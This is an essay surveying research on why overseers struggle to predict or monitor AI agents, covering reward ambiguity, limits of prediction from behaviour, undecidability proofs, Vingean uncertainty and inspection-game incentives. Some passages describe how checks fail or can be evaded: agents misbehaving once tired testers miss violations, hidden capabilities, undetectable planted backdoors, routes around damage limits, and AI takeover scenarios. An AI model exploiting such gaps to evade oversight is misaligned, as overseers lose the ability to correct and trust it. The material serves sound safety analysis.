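This should trouble an overseer who only needs to predict an AI's actions less than it first appears. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the policy perfectly and can predict every action. If both planner and reward carry over unchanged to a new environment, the competent agent and its anti-rational counterpart will behave identically there too. Armstrong and Mindermann worried instead that a machine would infer the wrong reward and then try to satisfy it. They cite a proof that, whatever such a machine does,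 its shortfall under some reward is at least half the worst possible.

The ambiguity matters to an overseer when the planner changes but the reward does not, as happens whenever developers train an agent to be more capable. An agent could plausibly want something it doesn't yet have the skill to get, even if perfect anti-rationality is far-fetched. Suppose an agent has never used another team's credentials. It may respect the boundary, or it may never have found them, and its record would look the same either way. Making the agent better at searching a file system is harmless in the first case but will cause an incident in the second.

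People do routinely infer one another's preferences, and they often agree about what those preferences are. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which preferences are likely and what behaviour is reasonable. People can't get these assumptions from observation alone, since observed behaviour is consistent with every reward function. Whether the assumptions that work between humans also work for a neural network is an open question.

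Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, an AI's overseer knows how a developer trained the agent. Training that rewards success makes it very unlikely that an agent systematically defeats its own aims. But if several aims would have earned the same reward in training, knowing how the agent was trained does much less to show which one it has. In the example of the two agents that always asked before deleting, a developer who rewarded asking could have produced either one.

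### A known goal and unknown beliefs

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, grant the overseer much more. In their basic set-up, the AI always picks the decision it expects to bring the most utility, and the overseer can see what that utility is. The AI has also learned the correct effects of its decisions in the environment where the overseer watched it. The researchers then ask whether the overseer can predict the AI in a changed environment. Often it still cannot, because it does not know what the AI thinks the change will do.

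The AI's beliefs are represented as a structural causal model, which is a list of variables with a function for each that sets its value from some of the other variables and from hidden factors. The model gives the frequencies of events, and it can also be used to calculate what would happen if somebody forced a variable to take a particular value. This is done by replacing that variable's usual function with the value.

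The assumption that links the AI's model to the record is called grounding. An AI is grounded in an environment if

$$\hat P_d(V) = P_d(V) \quad\text{for every decision } d$$

where $V$ stands for all the variables, $P_d$ for their real probabilities after decision $d$, and $\hat P_d$ for the probabilities in the AI's model. In other words, the AI is right about what follows from each decision. Bellot and colleagues suggest that this might be reasonable for an AI that a developer trained by reinforcement learning in that environment. They also assume that the overseer knows the results of every available decision, so the AI must have tried each of them at some point. A record of an AI that always did the same thing would not be enough.

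The overseer wants to know the preference gap $\Delta_{d>d^*}$, which is the expected utility of decision $d$ minus that of decision $d^*$ in the changed environment, as the AI sees it. Many different world models are consistent with the AI's recorded actions, and each gives its own value for the gap. If the gap is above zero even in the model where it is smallest, the AI will not choose $d^*$. Bellot and colleagues call an AI weakly predictable if the overseer can rule out at least one decision in this way, and strongly predictable if it can rule out all but one. Weak predictability is enough if the overseer can rule out the dangerous decision.

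Their first theorem covers changes in which something forces a variable $Z$ to a known value $z$. Let $Y$ be the AI's utility on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $c$ be any information it sees before it decides. Three numbers from the record matter for each decision $d$. The first, $q_d$, is the share of cases in which $Z$ had the value $z$. The second, $k_d$, is the share in which the AI also saw $c$, and the third, $m_d$, is the average utility in those cases. The lowest and highest values that the AI could place on $d$ after the change are then

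$$L(d) = \frac{k_d\,m_d}{1 - q_d + k_d} \qquad\text{and}\qquad H(d) = \frac{1 - q_d + k_d\,m_d}{1 - q_d + k_d}$$

The AI is weakly predictable exactly when $L(d) > H(d^*)$ for some pair of decisions $d$ and $d^*$. If the AI has no extra information about the case, and the outcome is simply good ($Y=1$) or bad ($Y=0$), the condition reduces to

$$P_d(Z{=}z,\,Y{=}1) + P_{d^*}(Z{=}z,\,Y{=}0) - 1 > 0$$

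When no pair of decisions meets the condition, then for any decision the overseer wants to rule out, there are two world models that fit the record perfectly. The AI would reject the decision under one of them and might well choose it under the other, so the problem is not a lack of data.

### The medical example

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. The outcome also depends on blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1. In the record, treatment 1 succeeds in 60% of patients and treatment 0 in 40%, so the AI prefers treatment 1. A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes blood pressure at 1. Which treatment will it choose?

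In this example, there are five equally common types of patient, who differ in ways nobody can observe. The table shows two world models the AI might have.

| Patient type | Blood pressure in the record | Outcome in the record (treatment 0 / 1) | With the drug, model A (0 / 1) | With the drug, model B (0 / 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | bad / good | bad / good | bad / good |
| 2 | 0 | bad / good | bad / bad | good / bad |
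| 3 | 0 | good / bad | bad / good | good / bad |
| 4 | 1 | good / good | good / good | good / good |
| 5 | 0 | bad / bad | bad / good | good / bad |
| Success rate | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

Both models fit everything in the record and agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure is already 1. They differ only about how the other three types would respond to a drug that none of them took. An AI with model A would choose treatment 1 for patients on the drug, while an AI with model B would choose treatment 0.

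The formula shows how far apart such models can be. In the record, 40% of patients have blood pressure 1 and do well on treatment 1, and 20% have blood pressure 1 and do badly on treatment 0. The lowest possible preference gap in favour of treatment 1 is therefore

$$0.4 + 0.2 - 1 = -0.4$$

No patient with blood pressure 1 did badly on treatment 1, and 20% of all patients had blood pressure 1 and did well on treatment 0. So the lowest possible gap in favour of treatment 0 is

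$$0 + 0.2 - 1 = -0.8$$

Both bounds are negative, so the overseer can't rule out either treatment. The AI might think treatment 1 is up to 80 percentage points better for these patients or up to 40 points worse. Model B is an example of the worst case for treatment 1, since 40% minus 80% is −0.4.

The range is that wide because of the 60% of patients whose blood pressure was 0. An overseer can't tell from the record what the AI expects for them once the drug changes their blood pressure. The AI may expect all of them to do well on one treatment and badly on the other, or the reverse.

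Neither probability in the shortened condition can exceed the share of the record in which $Z$ already had the value in question. If that share is half or less whichever decision the AI makes, the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, and the overseer can't rule out anything, however lopsided the outcomes were. The share will often be that low for deliberate changes to an AI's environment, because people tend to ask about a change when it would create conditions that used to be rare.

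A defender of the record can reasonably reply that the bounds cover every possible world model and ignore how likely each one is. Model B is strange because in it the drug makes treatment 0 work for everyone whose blood pressure it changes, and treatment 1 work for none of them. Suppose instead that the AI expects patients on the drug to respond like patients who had blood pressure 1 naturally. In the record, treatment 1 worked for all of those patients and treatment 0 for half of them. The gap is then 0.5, and the overseer can confidently predict treatment 1.

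Bellot and colleagues show that even a milder assumption of this kind narrows the bounds. But the overseer has to get that assumption from somewhere other than the record, and it must hold for the AI's beliefs as well as for medicine. Patients with naturally different blood pressure often differ in other ways too, so a competent AI might have good reason not to make the assumption.

### When the overseer knows less

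The medical AI is an easy case because the overseer knows its goal and exactly what the drug does. Bellot and colleagues also consider cases where the overseer is uncertain about either one.

Suppose the AI has learned a goal that only resembles the official one, such as improving the patient's health as the AI understands it, rather than the biomarker that doctors measure. If at least 90% of the patients who are healthy by the biomarker are also healthy by the AI's standard, the bounds fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. If the overseer knows nothing about how the two goals are related, both bounds fall to −1, the lowest value the gap can take, and the record no longer helps predict the AI's choice under the drug. A small error in the AI's beliefs about the observed environment lowers the bounds less than this. When Bellot and colleagues allowed a discrepancy of 0.1 between the AI's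 probabilities and the real ones, they estimated the bounds at −0.55 and −0.88.

An overseer who can't say what has changed is in a worse position. For example, a hospital might tell the AI that it will now treat patients in another city, where blood pressure works somewhat differently, without saying how. Bellot and colleagues prove in their third theorem that after an unspecified change like this, the overseer can't rule out any decision. The AI might believe the change has almost any effect, so the gap between any two decisions could be as low as −1, whatever the record contains.

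Giving the AI data about the new setting helps somewhat. If the AI learns that 90% of the new patients have blood pressure 1, compared with 40% of the old ones, the overseer can show that the gap in favour of treatment 1 is at least about −0.55 for patients with that blood pressure. The bound on treatment 0 remains −1.

An overseer can't infer some of an AI's beliefs from its behaviour, even when circumstances stay the same. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an AI sees its own decisions as fair, in the sense that it thinks a patient would have done equally well as a member of a different group. They prove that an overseer can't determine this from behaviour. Any record of behaviour is consistent with an AI that thinks group membership makes no difference. But the range of differences the AI might believe in always has a width of 1, the full length of the utility scale, so the overseer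 can never establish that the AI believes itself to be even roughly fair.

### Watching in more places, and choosing where

Bellot and colleagues' second theorem implies that an overseer can predict an AI somewhat better if the AI has worked in several environments and understands the effects of its decisions in all of them. The AI's world model then has to fit the records from every environment, so the overseer can use whichever record gives the tightest bound on each decision.

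Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new drug fixes blood pressure and heart rate at particular values, and only 30% of patients in the ordinary record have both values. The best possible bound from that record is 0.3 + 0.3 − 1 = −0.4, so the overseer cannot rule out either treatment. But suppose the AI has also worked in a trial where another drug fixed only blood pressure, and 90% of the patients had the heart rate that the new drug produces. If 80% of all patients in the trial had that heart rate and did well on treatment 1, and 60% had it and did badly on treatment 0, the bound is 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4. The overseer can then conclude that the AI will not choose treatment 0 for patients on the new drug, even though nobody has watched it treat one.

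Amin and Singh go further and let the observer design the environments. In their maze, the observer can move the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If the agent now goes to y and stays there, the observer learns that y is valuable after all. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting seven extra steps for x reduces its worth to $0.9^7$, or about 48%, so an agent that settles for y must value it at least 48% as much as x.

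If the observer can build any environment at all, a few experiments are enough to recover the entire reward, apart from its units. Amin and Singh's procedure has two stages:

- The observer gives the agent choices between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, and keeps the winners. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same process finds the worst one.
- For every other state, the observer offers a choice between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states. By adjusting the odds, the observer can find the point at which the agent is indifferent. If that happens when the gamble has a 70% chance of the best state, the state in question is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

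The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. With 1,000 states and an error of 1%, it takes about 27 experiments: ten to find the best state, ten to find the worst and seven to measure all the others.

Amin and Singh acknowledge that an observer can't realistically influence an environment so freely. They also describe an observer who chooses from a limited set of environments, picking at each step the one that will eliminate the most candidate rewards. An AI's overseer can come closer to the ideal by running the same model in many simulated environments, but nobody has a complete list of the states a coding agent might reach.

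The overseer may not need to know the exact reward. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses multiple tasks to resolve the ambiguity, aiming to generalise to new tasks. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that if the environments differ in a suitable mathematical sense, what an observer learns in them will transfer even if the reward remains partly ambiguous. When several agents interact, each agent's reward is ambiguous. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, the learner therefore creates different situations for the other agent and infers only the part of its reward that matters to their interaction. Inferred rewards have also been useful in practice, for instance in predicting trajectories and guiding self-driving vehicles in new driving environments.

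These replies seriously weaken the claim that a record can never reveal goals. A varied record from well-chosen environments reveals a lot about an agent that competently pursues one stable goal. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that more environments do not necessarily help when the agent's competence is unknown, because every choice it makes in a new environment may also be a mistake. The overseer also learns nothing useful from the experiments if the agent recognises them as experiments and behaves differently elsewhere.

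### Asking for the agent's reasons

People who accept the argument usually conclude that the overseer needs access to the agent's reasons as well as its actions. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano coined the term "informed oversight" for a version of this problem that arises even when nobody is trying to predict the agent. An overseer who rewards an agent for good work must be able to tell whether the work is good, and seeing the work may not be enough, even if the overseer is more intelligent than the agent.

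Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a page on a wiki about AI alignment, explains this with a Sudoku puzzle. The overseer asks the agent to fill in some of the squares, and wants the entries to form part of a correct solution to the whole puzzle. The agent works out a full solution and hands over a piece of it. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but the puzzle has many solutions, and most of those that the overseer finds don't match the agent's entries. A mismatch doesn't show that the agent is wrong. To find out, the overseer would have to solve a new and possibly much harder puzzle in which the agent's entries are fixed. (A newspaper Sudoku has only one solution and is easy for a computer, so the example needs a large puzzle with many solutions.)

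The overseer in this example has seen every action the agent took, since the agent only filled in squares. An agent that guessed plausible entries would receive the same reward as one that did the work. The overseer lacks the rest of the solution, which the agent had in mind when it acted. With the full solution, anyone can check the rows, columns and boxes in a few minutes.

In this case the remedy is to ask the agent to show its full solution. A comment on the Arbital page points out that some problems have no such remedy, because there may be a short proof that a piece of work is bad but none that it is good. For example, if the overseer asks for an original picture, a single earlier picture could prove that the agent copied, but no document of reasonable length could prove that it didn't. The overseer would have to know how the agent produced the picture. The page discusses letting the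 overseer see the agent's thought processes and so use everything the agent knows. But the overseer must then understand how the agent's mind is organised, and the page expresses a preference for a solution that assumes less about this.

A related proposal is to look inside the agent for its target. An agent that steers towards some outcome must have some way of telling actions that lead there from actions that don't, so its workings must contain information about the outcome, which proponents call internal target information. A thermostat, for example, compares the temperature of the room with a stored number, and anyone who finds that number can predict what temperature the room will reach. An agent that plans has to score the outcomes it imagines, and its scoring method contains the target. An overseer who could read the target could shut down an agent with a dangerous one before the agent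 did anything wrong.

Looking inside the agent would avoid the ambiguity of the record, because two agents with the same record and different targets must differ internally. This is much harder with a neural network than with a thermostat, because a network's target isn't labelled and may not be stored in a single place. An agent can also rely on many habits that happen to lead to the same result, in which case the overseer might find the habits but no target. Experiments are needed to measure how much today's methods of reading a model's reasoning and activations improve predictions.

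Even knowing an AI's goal perfectly would not be enough to predict its actions. The overseer of the medical AI knew from the start that it was trying to maximise the number of good outcomes, but still couldn't say which treatment it would choose, because that depended on what the AI thought the second drug would do. For this reason, Bellot and colleagues argue for working out what world models AIs have, and for designing those models deliberately, instead of relying on behaviour alone.

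## The view that a more capable system surprises even those who see everything

In chess, both players see the whole board, and everyone knows that a chess engine is trying to win. A weaker player can predict with great confidence that he will lose to the engine, but he still can't say what move it will make next. If he could do so on every turn, he could play those moves himself and would be as strong as the engine.

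Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named Vingean uncertainty after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write convincingly about a mind much better than his own. In this state, according to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an observer of a sufficiently intelligent program becomes less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their final result. The designers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could inspect any part of the program they had written, but they gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they made it play better than they did.

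### What a weaker player can predict

Arbital illustrates the difference between predicting moves and predicting outcomes with an imaginary chess opponent called RandomBlue. On every turn, the observer writes down how likely each of Deep Blue's possible moves seems, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents. But a good player would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue, because a long series of random picks will eventually include a blunder.

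An unexpected move also has opposite implications. Deep Blue plays a move $z$ only if

$$EU[z] > EU[y] \quad\text{for every other legal move } y$$

where $EU$ is its own estimate of the chance of winning after that move. If $z$ looked poor to the observer, Deep Blue has probably seen something good about it, and the observer should expect to lose sooner. If RandomBlue plays $z$, the explanation is luck, and the observer should expect to win sooner. A coding agent falls somewhere between the two. When it issues a delete command that nobody expected, it may have worked out that the branches are obsolete or it may have made a mistake, and the overseer can't assume either.

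Vingean uncertainty applies mainly to exact actions, and even some of those can be predicted. A weak chess player can predict many of an engine's moves, such as obvious recaptures. But someone who predicts nine moves in ten will miss about four in a forty-move game, and one of those may decide the result.

Rates and outcomes remain predictable, since anyone can look up how often the engine beats players of a given strength. Ruling out a class of actions is harder. The rules of chess exclude illegal moves, but an observer can't safely exclude moves that look foolish. Dennett's predictor expects an engine to take an undefended queen, but a strong engine will occasionally leave the queen because it has found a better move.

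The uncertainty disappears in very simple, closed domains. Nobody can play noughts and crosses at a superhuman level, because people already know the best moves. Much of a coding agent's work, such as renaming a file, is just as predictable.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim to predictions made "without machine aid". A reader there objects that a person could carry out all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper and arrive at its exact move. This is correct, and an overseer who can rerun a model can do this in practice. However, a weak player who learns the engine's move a minute early still doesn't know what it will lead to. An overseer looking at a command awaiting approval is in much the same position.

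Outcomes are also unusually easy to predict in chess, because the only outcome that matters is the one the engine is trying to bring about. If the weaker player cared less about winning than about keeping one particular knight, knowing that the engine plays to win would help him very little in predicting what will happen to the knight.

### Whether anyone can foresee what a system will be able to do

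A person who expects Deep Blue to win already knows that it is good at chess. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy doubts that overseers of advanced AI will know in the same way what it is good at. In *On monitorability of AI* (2024), he argues that no monitor, human or machine, can reliably foresee some of an advanced system's capabilities before they appear.

He defines monitorability as the ability to predict, for any input, which advanced capabilities the system will show:

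$$M(A): I \to \mathcal{P}(U)$$

Here $A$ is the AI system, $I$ is the set of possible inputs, $U$ is the set of potential advanced capabilities, and $\mathcal{P}(U)$ is the set of all combinations of them. Monitorability is high only if the predictions are accurate for every input, so even one unforeseen skill on one strange input would count against it. A model that reads a few thousand words at a time has more possible inputs than anyone could list. An overseer could fall short of this standard and still anticipate nearly everything important.

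Yampolskiy's main argument is that large models acquire skills nobody trained them for, and that such emergent properties by definition can't be detected in advance. But if "emergent" means unforeseeable, someone still has to show that the capabilities of AI systems are emergent in that sense. Some researchers have argued that the beginnings of these skills were already present in smaller models, where tests could have found them. Yampolskiy replies that this doesn't help with capabilities that nobody tests for. He is right, since a model's skill may stay unknown until someone happens to give it the right input, but better searches, such as OpenAI's audit for new kinds of misconduct, can leave fewer such skills undiscovered.

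Yampolskiy also appeals to computational irreducibility, Stephen Wolfram's idea that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to run them through every step. He doesn't prove that AI systems are irreducible in the respects that matter for safety. In chess, the result can be easy to predict even though there may be no way to find the engine's exact moves without running it.

Other arguments on his list concern the limits of human overseers, who are slower than AI systems and understand less. He extends the claim to AI monitors, arguing that a specialised monitor would lack the breadth to assess a general system and that agents working at very different speeds can't usefully interact. Neither reason applies to a monitor as fast and as general as the system it watches. He adds that assessing a system's state would require stopping it from learning. But a developer can save a copy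 of the weights and study the copy while the original keeps learning. This will show what the system could do when the developer made the copy, though not what it has learned since.

Goldwasser and colleagues, whom Yampolskiy cites, proved that in some kinds of model a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect, even with access to the complete code. This is the most troubling result for an overseer who can see a model's internals. But it depends on someone deliberately hiding something, so it doesn't indicate how often ordinary training produces such surprises.

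Yampolskiy accepts that people may be able to predict the development of specific capabilities. He also recommends partial measures, such as logging everything a system thinks and does and building it from separate modules. His arguments give good reason to expect some surprises, but they don't show that an overseer's other forecasts will fail.

### Programs that no method can check

Computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute, offers a more rigorous argument. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can take every other program, together with its input, and correctly determine whether it will ever stop. This is called the halting problem. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use it to prove that no program can always determine whether another one will harm people. The proof has four steps:

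- Suppose there is a checker, Harm, that always gives the right answer for any program and input.
- Take any program $T$ and input $I$, and write a new program called HaltHarm. It first runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation, and if $T$ stops, it does something harmful.
- HaltHarm then causes harm if and only if $T$ stops.
- The checker's verdict on HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether $T$ stops. Since Turing proved that no program can do this for every $T$ and $I$, the checker cannot exist.

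Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. No method can be right about such a property for every possible program and also always finish. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces a proof that uses the same trick, constructing a program that first runs $T$ and then behaves like some program with the property. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives examples of such properties that are closer to an overseer's concerns, such as whether an agent uses only approved connections to other software or stays within its refund limit.

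Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper who knows the rules, can read a program's entire code and has unlimited time, which is as close to full visibility as an overseer could get. Suppose the rule is that a program must never open a certain safe. If a program opens it, the gatekeeper has proof of a violation. But a program that has left the safe closed for a thousand steps might open it on the next one. Pérez-Acle proves that no system of checkable evidence can clear every safe program without also clearing an unsafe one. Adding rules never solves this, because any rulebook that clears only safe programs will fail to clear some safe program of about the same length as the rulebook.

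Some other rules are harder to enforce, because a gatekeeper can't even confirm every violation. If a rule says a program must eventually answer every request, a gatekeeper who sees an unanswered request may not be able to tell whether the program is slow or will never reply.

These theorems show that no single method works for all programs, but an overseer usually needs one that works for a particular system. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) stresses this difference. It presents a proof that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI will always satisfy a given standard, and concludes that developers should build AI with guarantees from the start instead of trying to align an arbitrary one. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues also note that some programs can be predicted despite the halting problem. In an earlier version of their paper (2016), they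 pointed out that people run billions of programs without any proof of safety and are confident, for practical purposes, that nothing terrible will happen. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty is not typical and comes from programs designed to cause it.

The theorems also have little to do with intelligence. The proof about harm applies equally to an ordinary laptop, which can run any program its owner gives it, so the proof gives no reason to think that a more capable system is harder to predict.

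Still, knowing exactly which program is running doesn't always help an overseer predict what it will do. Pérez-Acle describes a short program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The code is easy to understand, but the safe will stay closed only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742. Tests of up to a million steps found nothing wrong, but the program could still open the safe later.

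Even tiny programs can be very hard to analyse. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers, simple machines that write as many marks as possible on a tape before they stop. The record holder among machines with five internal states, found in 1989, stops after 47,176,870 steps. In 2016, nobody could yet prove that about 40 other five-state machines would run forever. Volunteers settled the last of these cases in 2024, so people can understand every machine in a restricted class even though no method works for all classes. But that was 35 years after the record holder was found, and one six-state machine runs for more than $10^{36534}$ steps.

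A language model is easier to check in one respect, because it does a fixed amount of computation for each word and its sessions have a maximum length. Pérez-Acle proves that a time limit makes every rule checkable in principle. However, any checker that is always right must take nearly the whole time limit on some programs, so checking those is hardly faster than running them. A coding agent also writes programs in general-purpose languages, and these could in principle do anything a computer can do.

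Alfonseca and colleagues reject allowing only simple, provable programs, because a superintelligence would need general programming languages and detailed information about the world to help with problems like epidemics and climate change. This argument is about usefulness and isn't part of their theorem. They acknowledge that approximate methods are possible. Most overseers would be happy with the best case they describe, in which the error rate is arbitrarily small but never zero.

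### Consequences the AI has not thought about

According to *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, a page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, many people in the AI industry expect to catch a deceptive AI by reading its mind. They argue that even if they couldn't follow the AI's plan, it would have to think about deceiving them at least once, and they would see that thought. The page's first answer is that people are currently bad at reading AIs' thoughts.

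*Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (johnswentworth, 2022), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that an AI could wipe out humanity without ever thinking about doing so. He compares this to the Hawaii chaff flower, which he says died out because people built things nearby without paying it any attention. Someone who could read the builders' minds would have found no plan to kill the flower. To raise the alarm, an overseer would have to work out the consequences of the AI's plans without help from its thoughts.

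The coding agent could easily do something similar on a small scale. Suppose a colleague's overnight job depends on one of the old branches, and the agent doesn't know about it. The agent would reason about tidying up, and the colleague wouldn't appear even in a perfect record of that reasoning.

Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that people would try to notice and stop an AI that was gaining power, so an AI that succeeded would probably have had to think about what they would notice. People could also ask the AI every five minutes whether they would be happy with the results of its plans. Shlegeris thinks a capable AI would usually know the answer, so a false answer would probably be deliberate.

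johnswentworth replied that someone much more capable than his opponents can often ignore them. In a political dispute with people who can barely organise a protest, he would find the one or two officials who mattered and persuade them, without giving the protesters much thought. He also doubts that an AI's answer would reflect what it really expects. It might simply produce the sort of text that usually follows such a question, and an overseer who checked its thoughts would find no attempt to deceive.

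Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, argued that an AI running on computers that people watch and can switch off has to avoid many easy plans, such as asking for more resources, because they would reveal that its aims are not what people wanted. To avoid those plans, it must either be thinking about how people would react or have picked up the habit in training, where an overseer might have noticed. Shah was more sympathetic to the original argument when applied to an AI that had escaped onto the internet and ran on computers nobody oversaw.

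Another commenter, leogao, distinguished side effects the AI knows about from those it doesn't. A reliable way of getting the AI to reveal what it knows would expose the danger if the AI knows that its plan will harm people and doesn't care, but not if the AI is unaware of the harm.

Shlegeris and Shah make the stronger case about an AI taking over the world, at least while people can still switch it off. Unlike the flower, people can fight back, and an AI would have to take that into account. For less dramatic harms, such as deleting a branch, johnswentworth's argument seems right even for much weaker systems, because nobody resists until the branch is gone.

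### Checking an answer instead of finding it

Checking what a more capable system proposes is often enough for an overseer who can't foresee it, and checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. A weak chess player who would never have found a checkmate can confirm one by looking at the board. Likewise, an overseer can ask for a mathematical proof that a computer can verify, or for code that passes a set of tests.

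This works when people agree on what counts as success and short evidence can show it. Many good chess moves have no such evidence, because their point only becomes clear twenty moves later and depends on what the opponent does. Overseers who reward work face the same problem, as in the example of the incomplete Sudoku grid. In the comments on johnswentworth's post, Ramana Kumar observes that it is easy to set up feedback on whether something works, but not on whether people will be happy with the outcome.

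An overseer may also not know what to check. In johnswentworth's view, this is the main difficulty, because people who ask an AI whether they will be happy with a plan leave out effects they would dislike but never notice. The commenter William_S suggests rewarding an AI for writing critiques that persuade people they would be unhappy with a proposed action. The overseer would then only have to understand objections, not come up with them. For example, a critic with information about the overnight job could point out that the job needs the branch. William_S concedes that the critic might also learn to make good actions look bad, or that some consequences might be too complicated to explain. He considers the problem hard but possibly solvable.

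### Allowing only actions the overseer understands

Programmers already accept restrictions in exchange for predictability. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) gives the example of type systems, which restrict what programmers can write so that a compiler can guarantee certain properties before the program runs. The compiler also rejects some programs that would have worked.

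A gatekeeper can make the same trade by not insisting on a correct verdict for every program. Pérez-Acle describes a checkable list that includes every program the gatekeeper must allow and none that it must refuse. The list may include or omit any other program. Similarly, an employer could let the coding agent delete a branch only if the main body of code already contains all the work on it, so that no work would be lost. The agent would have to leave some abandoned branches alone, but that does very little harm.

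An overseer who permits only familiar methods gives up whatever a more capable system might have discovered, and this loss grows with the difficulty of the work. An overseer can also understand each action without understanding what a series of them will do. A weak chess player knows how every piece moves, and in that sense understands each of Deep Blue's moves, but still loses to it. *Intent-Driven Computing* similarly criticises guardrails around AI models for checking individual calls but not combinations of them. The rule about branches works because deleting a second fully merged branch is no more dangerous than deleting the first, which isn't true of most things an agent does.

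### Limiting the damage

An overseer can also limit what happens without predicting the actions that lead to it. If the payment system blocks refunds beyond a total of $500, the agent can't exceed that limit, whatever program it runs. This holds even though no method can determine for every program whether it would stay within the limit on its own. Breaking this kind of rule requires a specific step, such as making a payment, and whoever controls that step can block it.

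Such limits protect only against harms that somebody has thought of. The refund limit doesn't protect customers whom the agent wrongly turns away or misinforms. And a thousand agents with a limit of $500 each could together pay out $500,000.

Some rules can be broken without any one identifiable step that a gatekeeper could block. In Pérez-Acle's version of confidentiality, a program must publish the same output whichever of two secrets it receives. A single output may look harmless, and only a comparison with what the program would have published given the other secret can show a leak. A gatekeeper also cannot make an agent finish its work by blocking actions, although it can set a deadline.

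Finally, a limit is useful only if the agent can't get around it. That is easy to ensure when the agent has few ways of affecting the world. As the agent gains more of them and becomes more capable than the people who set the limit, those people have to foresee routes around it they might never have thought of themselves, which is the kind of prediction the limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

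## The view that monitoring works through incentives, not prediction

A train ticket inspector doesn't know which passengers haven't paid, but most people buy a ticket if the fine is large enough and inspections are common enough. The economist Gary Becker analysed crime this way in 1968, treating an offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of getting caught and the penalty. On this view, an overseer doesn't need to forecast an AI's next command or understand why the AI chose it, because the AI will follow the rules since it expects to lose more than it gains by breaking them.

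This approach is easier for the overseer than predicting a chess engine's moves, but it works only if the overseer can recognise a violation when it sees one and the agent takes the consequences into account when deciding what to do.

### The inspection game

Game theorists study this problem with an inspection game, in which an overseer decides whether to check and an agent decides whether to break a rule. Suppose a violation is worth 1 to the agent if it goes undetected and costs the agent 9 if the overseer catches it, while following the rule is worth 0. The overseer checks with probability $p$ and recognises a violation that it checks with probability $q$, the recognition rate. The chance of catching a violation is then $pq$, and on average a violation is worth

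$$(1-pq)\cdot 1 - pq\cdot 9 = 1 - 10pq$$

to the agent. The agent has no reason to violate when $pq$ is at least 0.1. An overseer who recognises every violation it checks can therefore deter this agent by checking one task in ten.

Full observability sets $p$ to 1, so whether the agent benefits from a violation depends on $q$. If the overseer recognises half of all violations, the agent loses 4 on average from each one. If the overseer recognises only one in twenty, the agent gains 0.5 on average and will keep violating, even though the overseer sees everything it does.

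Recognition rates that low occurred among the paid testers of Claude Code's approval prompts, whose rate fell from about 17% to about 5% during a session. With the payoffs above, a 17% rate would deter an agent but a 5% rate would not. An agent that knew this would behave well at first and misbehave once the tester got tired.

The overseer could also raise the penalty. If a violation gains the agent $g$ and getting caught costs it $L$, the condition for deterrence is

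$$pq \ge \frac{g}{g+L}$$

At a recognition rate of 5%, a penalty of 19 would be enough to deter an agent that gains 1, but an agent that gains 6 would require a penalty of 114. So the overseer doesn't need to forecast the agent's actions, but does need some idea of what the agent wants, which may not be clear from a record of its behaviour.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) develops a theory of incentives for agents whose preferences and capabilities are unknown. It assumes that an agent can hide a capability it has but can't fake one it lacks. For example, a capable coding agent can pretend that a task is too hard, but a weak agent can't pretend to have solved it if the overseer can check the solution. An overseer can therefore learn more about an agent's abilities from its successes than from its failures.

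### When checking is costly

An overseer who pays for each check may decide that some checks aren't worth it. Suppose the agent breaks a rule in a fraction $v$ of tasks, a check catches a violation with probability $q$, catching one is worth $b$, and each check costs $c$. A check is then worth $vqb - c$ on average. If that value is positive, the overseer will check every task, and the agent will stop breaking rules as long as $q$ is above 0.1. But then the checks find nothing, so the overseer stops checking and the agent starts breaking rules again.

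The two sides balance only when neither would gain by changing its behaviour. The overseer must be indifferent between checking and not checking, and the agent must be indifferent between violating and following the rule:

$$v^* = \frac{c}{qb} \qquad\text{and}\qquad p^* = \frac{0.1}{q}$$

Suppose the overseer recognises half of the violations it checks, gains 20 from catching one and loses 1 per check. The agent will violate in 10% of tasks, and the overseer will check 20% of tasks. If the loss per check falls to 0.1, the violation rate falls to 1%, and it approaches zero as the loss does. The overseer still checks 20% of tasks, because that rate makes the agent indifferent between violating and complying.

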